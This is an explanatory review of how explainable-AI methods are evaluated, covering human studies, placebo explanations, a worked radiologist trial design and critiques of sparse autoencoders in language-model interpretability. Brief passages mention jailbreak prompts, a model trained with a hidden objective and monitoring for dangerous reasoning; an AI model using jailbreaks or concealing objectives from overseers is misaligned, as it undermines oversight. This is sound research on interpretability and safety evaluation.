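A null result can mean that an explanation was uninformative, or that no explanation could have helped with the task. These possibilities are easier to tell apart when something else helped people in the same experiment. Feedback more than doubled how many of the question-answering model's answers people could predict, so people could clearly learn the task. Photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did in the original task with units, and the highlighted passages helped more than SHAP in document matching. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar result by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. In these cases, the problem lies with the explanations or with people's ability to use them.

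The task is more to blame in Colin and colleagues' experiment with two species of fox, because even a perfectly faithful heatmap could not have shown how the highlighted parts differed. Still, this is also a limitation of heatmaps, because many real tasks require telling similar things apart.

Defenders of explanation methods could reply that nobody uses them to predict a model's output, so forward simulation is the wrong test. An experiment with text classifiers, described in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, gives this reply some support. The explanations did not clearly help people predict outputs. When people instead had to edit a text to change the output, they did better with a simple model whose workings they could see, though not with explanations of the larger model BERT. The reply is weaker for fault-finding and fraud detection, because researchers often recommend explanations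 for those uses.

Most of the positive results come from explanations that gave people information they could apply directly. Feature weights helped with a table whose columns stayed the same, heatmaps helped when a classifier relied on an obvious background, and highlighted words helped with some decisions about text. TCAV helped people confirm a fault they already had reason to suspect. These results don't show that a heatmap gives people a general understanding of a complicated image classifier, and the experiments that came closest to testing this found a small benefit or none.

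## When is a human study needed, and what makes it informative?

Many of these experiments surprised the researchers who ran them, which is a reason to require one in every explainability paper. Some researchers think that requirement would be a mistake, and their arguments hold for some claims but not for others.

### The case against testing everything on people

Herman warned in 2017 that people reward explanations for being convincing. This adds to Jacovi and Goldberg's case against using human judgments to test faithfulness. If researchers keep the methods people like best, they may end up with the most persuasive methods rather than the most faithful.

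This is a good argument against asking people whether an explanation is right, but it doesn't apply to experiments that measure what people can do with an explanation. In their wavy-curve experiment, for example, Baer and colleagues already knew which heatmaps were correct and tested people only to find out whether correct heatmaps helped them.

Greenberg and Buxton, who study how people use computers, argued in 2008 that usability tests can kill good ideas if run too early. The first version of a new kind of explanation might fail because its colors are confusing or because it is unfamiliar. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar exception for immature methods. But this is only a reason to delay the test, and researchers who delay it should also wait to claim that their method helps people.

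Human studies also take time and money, which Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest is why machine learning researchers run so few. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) conceded in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow innovation. However, their two online experiments took participants about ten minutes or less and paid them $965 in total, with 200 people receiving $2 each and 113 receiving $5 each. The researchers' time would have cost far more, but cost is still a weak excuse for not testing a claim about lay people, though a better one when the claim is about doctors.

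Some researchers also complain that reviewers expect tests on a wide range of users, even for tools meant only for AI developers. They are right that the general public is the wrong group to test such a tool on, but its inventors could still test it on developers.

### Is a model that is interpretable by design exempt?

Suh and colleagues found papers claiming that their method needed no human experiment because it was explainable by design. Others implied that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or used ordinary language. Suh and colleagues replied that an explanation is like a signal, and the sender can't know that it has worked until someone confirms they understood it. Even short texts in a reader's own language can be confusing.

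*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) argues that if the model itself is the explanation, the explanation is automatically truthful, so researchers only have to test whether people understand it in the setting where they will use it. That test still requires a human study, because people can misread an accurate explanation. For example, Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that drawings of decision trees misled people into choosing the feature at the top of the tree as the most important one.

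They would also exempt counterfactual explanations from new human tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly. This seems too generous. Keane and colleagues found only seven papers that compared counterfactual methods in tests with people. A counterfactual can also be correct and still suggest a change that nobody would consider.

Sokol and Vogt's more useful idea is to evaluate the parts of an explanation system separately. The algorithm that computes which pixels mattered can be tested without participants, but the display that shows the result has to be tested with people. The same reasoning can apply to individual claims about the cat classifier.

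| Claim | What would test it | Needs people? |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap reflects what the classifier relied on | Planted signals, randomized weights and other tests of the network | No |
| The explanation uses fewer features than a rival's | A count of the features | No |
| People find the heatmap clear | Ratings from the intended users | Yes |
| The heatmap helps people predict the classifier's labels | Forward simulation with a control group | Yes |
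| The heatmap helps shelter staff catch wrong labels | A controlled experiment with shelter staff | Yes |

This follows Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim.

### How good are the existing studies?

A paper that includes a human study may still provide little evidence. Pičulin and colleagues analyzed 607 such papers and concluded that most of the studies had serious weaknesses, such as poor reproducibility, no discussion of limitations, and no baseline or placebo explanation. The participants and tasks also tended to have little in common with real users and work. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a 2025 survey, also found that many user studies lacked rigor.

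Some papers leave out basic facts about their participants. Of the 128 papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, so readers can't tell whether the people who praised a method were its inventors' colleagues. Some studies had only two or three experts. Many others recruited college students, although the intended users may be pilots or doctors.

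Suh and colleagues also describe studies that asked poor questions. Some asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic. Almost any method would pass such a test. Suh and colleagues did not count the papers that did this, so it is unclear how typical these examples are.

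Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers, and their main concern was sample size. In 194 of the papers (88.2%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether a null result means that the explanation failed or that the study was too small. Being preliminary would have been a reasonable excuse, but in only 11 papers did the researchers describe their work that way.

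Peters and Carman also classified 150 papers (68.2%) as drawing conclusions that were too broad, for instance about "users" or "people" in general. A single broad sentence was enough for a paper to be counted, and in one of their examples the only fault was writing "users prefer" instead of "users preferred". The 68.2% therefore includes some papers whose fault was little more than careless wording. Still, 127 of the 150 gave no justification for their sample size.

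They found no clear evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061). But among peer-reviewed papers alone, the ones with broader conclusions did have larger samples (p = 0.027), so this finding is fragile.

Even a large sample may not represent the people a study is meant to describe. In 107 of the 152 studies aimed at lay users, there was no sign that the researchers had asked participants about technical experience, even though many paid online participants may know how to program. In a separate review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman found that most studies had sampled only Western populations but drew more general conclusions. They cite psychological research in which people from Western and non-Western countries explained things differently. A study with only American participants can't resolve the open question of whether these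 differences affect how people use a heatmap.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation helps researchers tell whether people benefit from the information in an explanation or just from seeing one. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who asked people waiting at a copy machine to let them go first. For small requests, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. Eiband and colleagues found a similar effect with AI, where placebo explanations raised people's trust in a nutrition recommender as much as real ones did.

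Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested the effect with chess puzzles. After a wrong move in the practice puzzles, a program recommended the best move to every participant. One group got no explanation. A second got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program had recommended it. The third got useful information, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The researchers scored each puzzle as

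score = 1 / √(moves × seconds),

so someone who needed two moves and 50 seconds would score 0.1.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same team asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. A typical placebo explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The informative version added that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. Participants practiced on ten cases and then took a test with ten more.

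| Average test result | No explanation | Placebo | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Error in filing age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people with informative explanations did significantly better than people with placebos. The difference between the informative group and the group with no explanation was not statistically significant for chess or for the error in filing age (p = 0.073), but the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses in the Social Security test (p = 0.036). The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the results when it says that this group outperformed both others on objective measures.

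The placebo groups had the worst average results in both tests. This may be chance, but an empty explanation could also distract people or give them false confidence. If it does, a researcher who compares a new explanation only with a placebo will overestimate its benefit. In the Social Security test, the informative explanations reduced the average error by 0.53 years compared with the placebo, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. A study therefore needs both a placebo group and a group that gets no explanation.

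Shymanski and colleagues expected people to be more satisfied with a placebo than with no explanation, but neither experiment confirmed this. In the chess experiment, part of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people.

Satisfaction was also a poor guide to which explanations were informative. In the Social Security experiment, the team used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit the researchers chose. Passing this test is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference. The placebo and informative groups' average satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The team could not establish that the groups were similarly close in their ratings of how well the practice had prepared them or how much the explanations had helped.

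The researchers wrote all of these explanations by hand, and the informative ones taught people the task. The experiments are therefore good evidence about control groups and ratings, but not about methods such as LIME or SHAP.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared feature attributions with a placebo, random importance scores, in an experiment with 796 people. Real attributions were only marginally useful to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse decisions. With sparse data, people who saw random scores answered correctly 60.2% of the time. Without the placebo, a researcher who got a similar result with real attributions might have credited the attributions.

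Shymanski and colleagues would not call random scores a placebo, because they think false or misleading explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. "This move is the most advantageous" is true but useless, while a random score may lead a loan officer to think that an applicant's postal code mattered when it didn't. An explanation could therefore beat random scores just by being less misleading, so their objection has merit. But random scores should then be easy to beat, which makes the small benefit that Dinu and colleagues found more disappointing.

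### Why simplified tasks and ratings can mislead

Researchers can measure the wrong thing even with good control groups. Buçinca and colleagues compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of a meal's nutrients. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the more realistic task, 102 other people made the decisions themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

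The AI gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals it had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Each person who got explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the experiment.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Simplified task: predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
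| Realistic task: trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Realistic task: decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Realistic task: decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have concluded that people trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and that the two explanations were equally useful. In the realistic task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they were also worse at resisting its mistakes. A researcher who relied on ratings from the realistic task would therefore have preferred the explanation that made those mistakes harder to resist. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

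They think the results differed because the tasks required different amounts of mental effort. Someone who has to predict the AI's decision must study its explanation, but someone who has to judge a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In the simplified task, people found the ingredient lists more demanding. When they could ignore the lists, they may have done so and trusted the AI because it seemed able to identify ingredients.

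A smaller study of 11 people gives this idea some support. They did the realistic task while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, having people think aloud, a standard way of studying how they use software, can change the behavior researchers want to observe.

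The two main experiments differed in other ways. For example, participants in the simplified task saw the true fat content, which would have given away the answer in the realistic task. The experiments therefore don't prove that effort caused the reversal, but they show that results from a prediction task may not carry over to decisions. This is a reason for caution about the many forward simulation studies in this literature.

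Explanations helped overall. People who saw them alongside the AI's recommendations decided correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations and 46% for people without AI. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people who saw its explanations did no better than the AI.

### Designing a study with radiologists

Suppose a company has a model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and claims that "this heatmap helps radiologists spot the model's errors". This claim is about how well radiologists do a specific task, so only an experiment with radiologists can test it properly.

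The participants should be practicing radiologists from several hospitals who had no part in developing the model. Each reads 60 X-rays with the model's answers, 40 of them right and 20 wrong, and gives a diagnosis for each. CT scans of the same patients provide the correct diagnoses. The team picks the 20 errors at random from the model's real mistakes, because hand-picked ones might favor the heatmap. It doesn't ask the radiologists to rate the heatmap during the task or predict the model's answer, since that could make them study the heatmap more closely than they would at work.

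Most hospitals would not use a model that is wrong a third of the time, and that many errors might make the radiologists unusually suspicious. But if the model were wrong on 5% of X-rays, each radiologist would have to read 400 X-rays to see 20 errors.

The team randomly assigns the radiologists to three groups. All three see the model's answers, but one also sees the real heatmaps and another sees placebo heatmaps. The average of the model's heatmaps for many other X-rays with the same answer is a better placebo than random blobs, which might highlight the patient's shoulder and make radiologists stop trusting the model. The average highlights the areas that usually matter, which a radiologist already knows, but gives no information about the patient at hand. The team shifts it slightly each time so that it doesn't look identical.

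The main outcome is the share of the model's errors that the radiologists correct. Someone who always disagreed with the model would correct every error, so the team also measures how often radiologists overrule a correct answer. It can ask about trust and satisfaction at the end, but high ratings would not support the claim.

For the sample size, suppose that radiologists normally correct half of the errors (p₁ = 0.5) and that the team wants to be able to detect an increase to 60% (p₂ = 0.6). A standard formula gives the number of independent decisions needed in each group:

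n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. But 20 decisions by the same radiologist are not independent, because a careful reader will tend to catch many errors and a hurried one few. The team can allow for this by multiplying n by

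1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of errors each radiologist sees and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The study then needs about 1,117 decisions per group, which means 56 radiologists in each group and 168 in total. If each worked for two hours at $200 an hour, they would cost about $67,000.

These numbers are only a starting point. A pilot study could provide better estimates of p₁ and ρ, and the formula doesn't account for some X-rays being harder than others. The number of radiologists needed depends most on the size of the expected benefit. To detect an increase from 50% to 70%, the team would need only 14 per group. Studies with two or three experts, like some of those that Suh and colleagues found, have little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect.

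The team could save money by having each radiologist work under all three conditions, with different X-rays in each. Differences between careful and hurried readers would then largely cancel out, and about 20 radiologists might be enough if the heatmap helped them all to a similar degree. However, each would have to read 180 X-rays, and those who had already seen the real heatmaps might recognize the placebo.

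Before collecting data, the team preregisters the study by publishing its prediction and analysis plan. The prediction could be that radiologists with real heatmaps will correct more of the model's errors than either of the other groups, while overruling at most 5 percentage points more of its correct answers. The team needs both comparisons to succeed. With 56 people per group, the chance of that is below 80% even if the heatmap works as hoped, so the team should recruit somewhat more.

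The plan should also state which data to exclude. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of 371 attempts at the test puzzles because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. Such rules can be sensible, but when they are fixed in advance, readers know that the researchers didn't choose them for giving the best result.

If radiologists do better with the real heatmaps than with the model's answers alone, but no better than with the placebo, any extra picture might have had the same effect, perhaps by making them look for longer. If they do better with the real heatmaps only in comparison with the placebo, the placebo may have distracted them. If there is no clear difference, the confidence interval shows whether a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

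A positive result would support the claim for this model and for radiologists like those in the study, but it would not show that the heatmap is faithful.

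## Does the criticism apply to research on the internals of language models?

A trial with radiologists makes sense for a heatmap that radiologists will use, but much of the newer research on language models is not meant for such users. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a network from its components, and their readers are mostly other researchers. Mechanistic interpretability was a topic of 19% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, about the same share as feature attribution.

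*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. It divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. One of its examples is a small network that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. The network used Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

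Nobody would ask lay people whether they found that explanation clear. But critics can still ask whether researchers have tested their assumptions and whether they measure what they claim to measure.

### How researchers find and label features

Single units are a poor place to look for a language model's concepts because many units respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction across many units. Because only a few concepts are relevant to any one word, it should be possible to separate them.

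A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes the model's activity x at one layer, which is a list of numbers, and computes a much longer list z in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds x from z as closely as it can:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the strength of one "feature", and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimizes

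loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the total strength of the features, and λ sets how sparing the autoencoder must be with them. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the 2,304 numbers at one layer of Gemma 2, a small Google model, into 73,728 features. Depending on the version, between 80 and 320 of these were active at a time.

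The training doesn't reveal what any feature means, and nobody can study tens of thousands of them by hand, so researchers have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, 50 passages that activated the feature at various strengths, and 50 random passages that did not, and asked it to identify which ones activated the feature. The label's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

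This is much like forward simulation with a language model as the participant. It improves on looking at a few top examples because it also covers weaker activations. But a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a feature that responds only to dogs and cats, can still score well because few random passages mention any animal.

Averaging the scores can also mislead. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual average counts a feature that is active all the time no more than one that almost never is. Suppose 9,900 features each respond to one rare phrase, are active on 0.01% of words and have labels that score 0.95. Another 100 are active on half of all words, do nearly all the work of reconstruction, and score 0.55. The plain average is

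(9,900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.55) / 10,000 ≈ 0.95.

Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to about 0.56. Most of the features active on a randomly chosen word are ones that nobody can explain.

### Would a random network do as well?

The 2018 sanity checks of saliency methods have a direct counterpart in research on language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each label to judge whether marked words had activated that feature.

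The label scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model at the largest model size, but were lower at the smallest sizes. As a further control, the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

How can a network that has learned nothing have features with good labels? A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the few concepts present in the text and D contains their directions. If a layer multiplies this by random weights W, the result is

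Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The concepts remain sparse but have new directions, WD, and an autoencoder may be able to find them. Real networks also contain steps that are not multiplications. In Heap and colleagues' small-scale experiments, random networks with such steps preserved this structure and possibly strengthened it, but the team left open which effect explains the main result.

So the labels for the random networks are not wrong. If a feature responds to the word "cat" and is labeled "cat", a high score is correct. The control shows that a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. It can't show that the features of trained models are artifacts, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that they are.

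The team did find a difference when it measured how many different tokens (words or parts of words) activated each feature. It used the entropy −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random copies. Features from pure noise also had high entropy, so researchers would need to look at entropy together with the label scores.

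Heap and colleagues cite two other comparisons with results more favorable to the method. In an earlier experiment, label scores separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. In another, autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could check whether autoencoders found the right ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

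The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. In one test, they try to edit a fact by replacing some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table shows the results of this test for one design and the share of variance explained for another.

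| What the team kept random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions had to stay near their random starting values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Feature directions stayed at their random starting values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights stayed at their random starting values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second version also had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

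That conclusion seems right for label scores, but "random" is a generous description of the version that did best. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could produce

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. A feature could therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever direction training preferred. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, which suggests that learning does contribute something these two tests can detect.

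### How do sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods?

If features capture a model's concepts, they should help people detect those concepts or control the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two versions of Gemma 2. It took its concepts, 500 for each of four layers, from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage.

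In the detection task, each method had to distinguish passages that contained a concept from passages that did not. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

In the steering task, the aim was to make the model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to unrelated requests. With most of the methods, this means adding a multiple of some direction to the model's activity while it writes. One simple way to get a direction is to subtract averages:

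w = average activity with the concept − average activity without it.

A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (c), following the request (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any of the three would score 0.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
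|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows help explain why the autoencoders did badly. When the team ignored the labels and used examples to choose the feature that best matched each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that a suitable feature often existed, but the published labels led to a different one. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels. However, choosing better features did not improve steering, and a detection score of 0.917 is still hardly better than the score from counting words.

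Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the autoencoders had not been tested fairly. They replaced the automatic labels with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others became a candidate for that label. They kept the 50 best matches that passed two other filters, then ran the AxBench steering test. On several of the sites, features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompting.

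The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, while the autoencoders were scored on popular topics for which a good feature was known to exist. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, so they were probably easier. Features did nearly as well as prompting on the rating for the concept alone, which is a better result for the method. When researchers turned up a "baseball" feature, the model usually wrote about baseball. This is causal evidence for the label, which top passages cannot provide, and the result held on a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop their procedure.

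Smith and colleagues chose a task with more practical value, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on one set of prompts and tested them on different ones, including new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. The team expected classifiers based on a few understandable features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they would have less chance to learn irrelevant patterns.

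Instead, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity, did better on the new prompts. It scored 0.999 on the same scale as detection in AxBench. Single autoencoder features did much worse even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features matched the probe on familiar kinds of prompts but not on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to discard relevant information, since a linear probe did worse on the new prompts when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity.

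Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results across many datasets. Features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve performance.

Sam Marks, who had worked on removing unwanted features from classifiers, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder, which split a model's activity completely into understandable concepts, might not produce better classifiers. The experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. Another participant in the same discussion added that the model's concept of harm may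 differ slightly from the one in the datasets, in which case an autoencoder that found the model's concept would appear to have failed. The participant suggested testing whether features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

This is a good objection to treating the DeepMind results as proof that autoencoders find the wrong concepts. It matters less for detecting harmful requests, because the linear probe does that better and with less compute. All of these experiments used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest current ones.

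### Has anyone tested whether people understand more?

In the experiments above, language models did most of the work that people could have done. They wrote the labels, tested them and rated the steered answers. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers, but only to check the AI judge. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge in some cases, and the trial found no clear evidence that the judge favored one method. The researchers also noticed that the judge gave a 0 to some answers that matched the intended topic. These findings help assess the benchmark, but they don't show whether a label helped anyone understand the model.

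A label score can't replace such a test because it measures only whether a reader can predict when a feature will be active. What Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding is closer to being able to predict what the language model will write from knowing which features are active.

The best evidence that people learn something from autoencoder features comes from researchers' reports about their own work. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had learned from the autoencoder.

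This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call an application-grounded evaluation, but there was no control group of researchers working without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets, and the DeepMind team thought those methods would have worked on its data too.

Marks gives two more examples in which a promising result looked weaker after someone tried a simple alternative. In one, researchers searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Autoencoders had seemed useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning also worked. In the other, people used their understanding of features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed someone's profession from a biography. Deleting gendered words did well too. Marks still thinks the second kind of task is promising, because people can remove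 an unwanted concept without examples that isolate it, which few other techniques allow.

Researchers could run a controlled experiment much like those on image units. Participants would see a prompt and two possible continuations, and predict which one the language model will write. One group would get the labels of the active features, another would get labels from an unrelated prompt as a placebo, and a third would get no labels. In a harder version, participants could pick a feature to switch off so that the model stops making a particular mistake. Researchers could test circuit diagrams, which show how features influence one another, in the same way.

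### Is it basic science?

Researchers who study model internals can reply that their work doesn't need user studies. Chemists judge a theory of bonding by whether it predicts how chemicals react, not by whether the public finds it clear. On this view, an account of a network should be judged by whether it predicts the network's behavior and whether changing the network has the expected effect. Moshkovitz and colleagues' exemption for research on model internals fits this view.

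The defense is sound, but it also commits researchers to those tests. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that this requires claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think mechanistic research comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps do, because researchers who intervene on a network more often make claims that could turn out to be false. The hand-built curve detectors are an example from image networks.

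One of their examples shows why a successful intervention isn't enough to establish what a neuron represents. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both accounts fit the data, and switching the neuron off has the same effect under either. But the model infers gender from profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor". To decide between the accounts, researchers need cases where they would lead to different results, such as a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

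Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility and as "maybe" on the other two. The evidence for this failure includes a case in which researchers used chat data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read text from the web. Korznikov and colleagues also cite findings that the features depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. Two researchers could therefore get different lists of concepts from the same model, and neither list would be definitive.

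Some of the other verdicts are harder to accept. Lee and colleagues rate attention as not falsifiable, yet Jain and Wallace tested a specific claim about attention and found strong evidence against it. Falsifiability is a property of claims, not methods. For example, "This feature represents baseball" is too vague to test unless "represents" is defined, but it is easy to test a more specific claim about the same feature, such as "Raising this feature will make the model write about baseball, and raising a random feature by the same amount will not."

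The basic-science defense also doesn't cover everything this research is for. Sharkey and colleagues list validation among the field's open problems, but their goals also include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and editing models to change their behavior. A company that relies on feature labels to decide whether a model is safe to release uses them much as a hospital would use a heatmap. It needs to know whether people reading those labels catch more problems than they would with a linear probe or a search through the training data, and how often a convincing label leads them to miss one.

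## What guidelines have been proposed, and are they followed?

Critics of explainability research have also written a lot of advice for it. Leavitt and Morcos presented their 2020 recommendations as a collection of good practices rather than as a discovery. Few researchers would object to them in principle, but putting them into practice is harder.

They mainly recommend stating a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and then running the experiment. They prefer hypotheses about causes, such as "changing this part of the network will change that part of the output". One example they consider worth following is a 2019 study of networks that generate images. The researchers changed sets of units in the networks and showed that these units controlled whether windows or people appeared in a picture. Showing only that the units were active whenever a picture contained a window would have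 been weaker evidence.

Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to be more skeptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels. Researchers should show a striking picture next to a baseline, such as a saliency map next to the output of an edge detector. They can also report how typical the picture is. If a heatmap neatly covers a cat's ears, readers should learn whether half of the other heatmaps do so too or only one in a hundred.

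The third recommendation is to quantify, which needn't be complicated. Leavitt and Morcos point out that Adebayo and colleagues used random weights and a rank correlation to reach most of their conclusions about saliency maps. Finally, researchers whose method is meant to inform people should check that it does. Leavitt and Morcos concede that deep learning researchers may feel uncomfortable running experiments on people, but think existing studies of heatmaps show how simple such experiments can be.

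### From a vague claim to a testable one

To show what a good hypothesis looks like, Leavitt and Morcos started with a bad one and improved it three times. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

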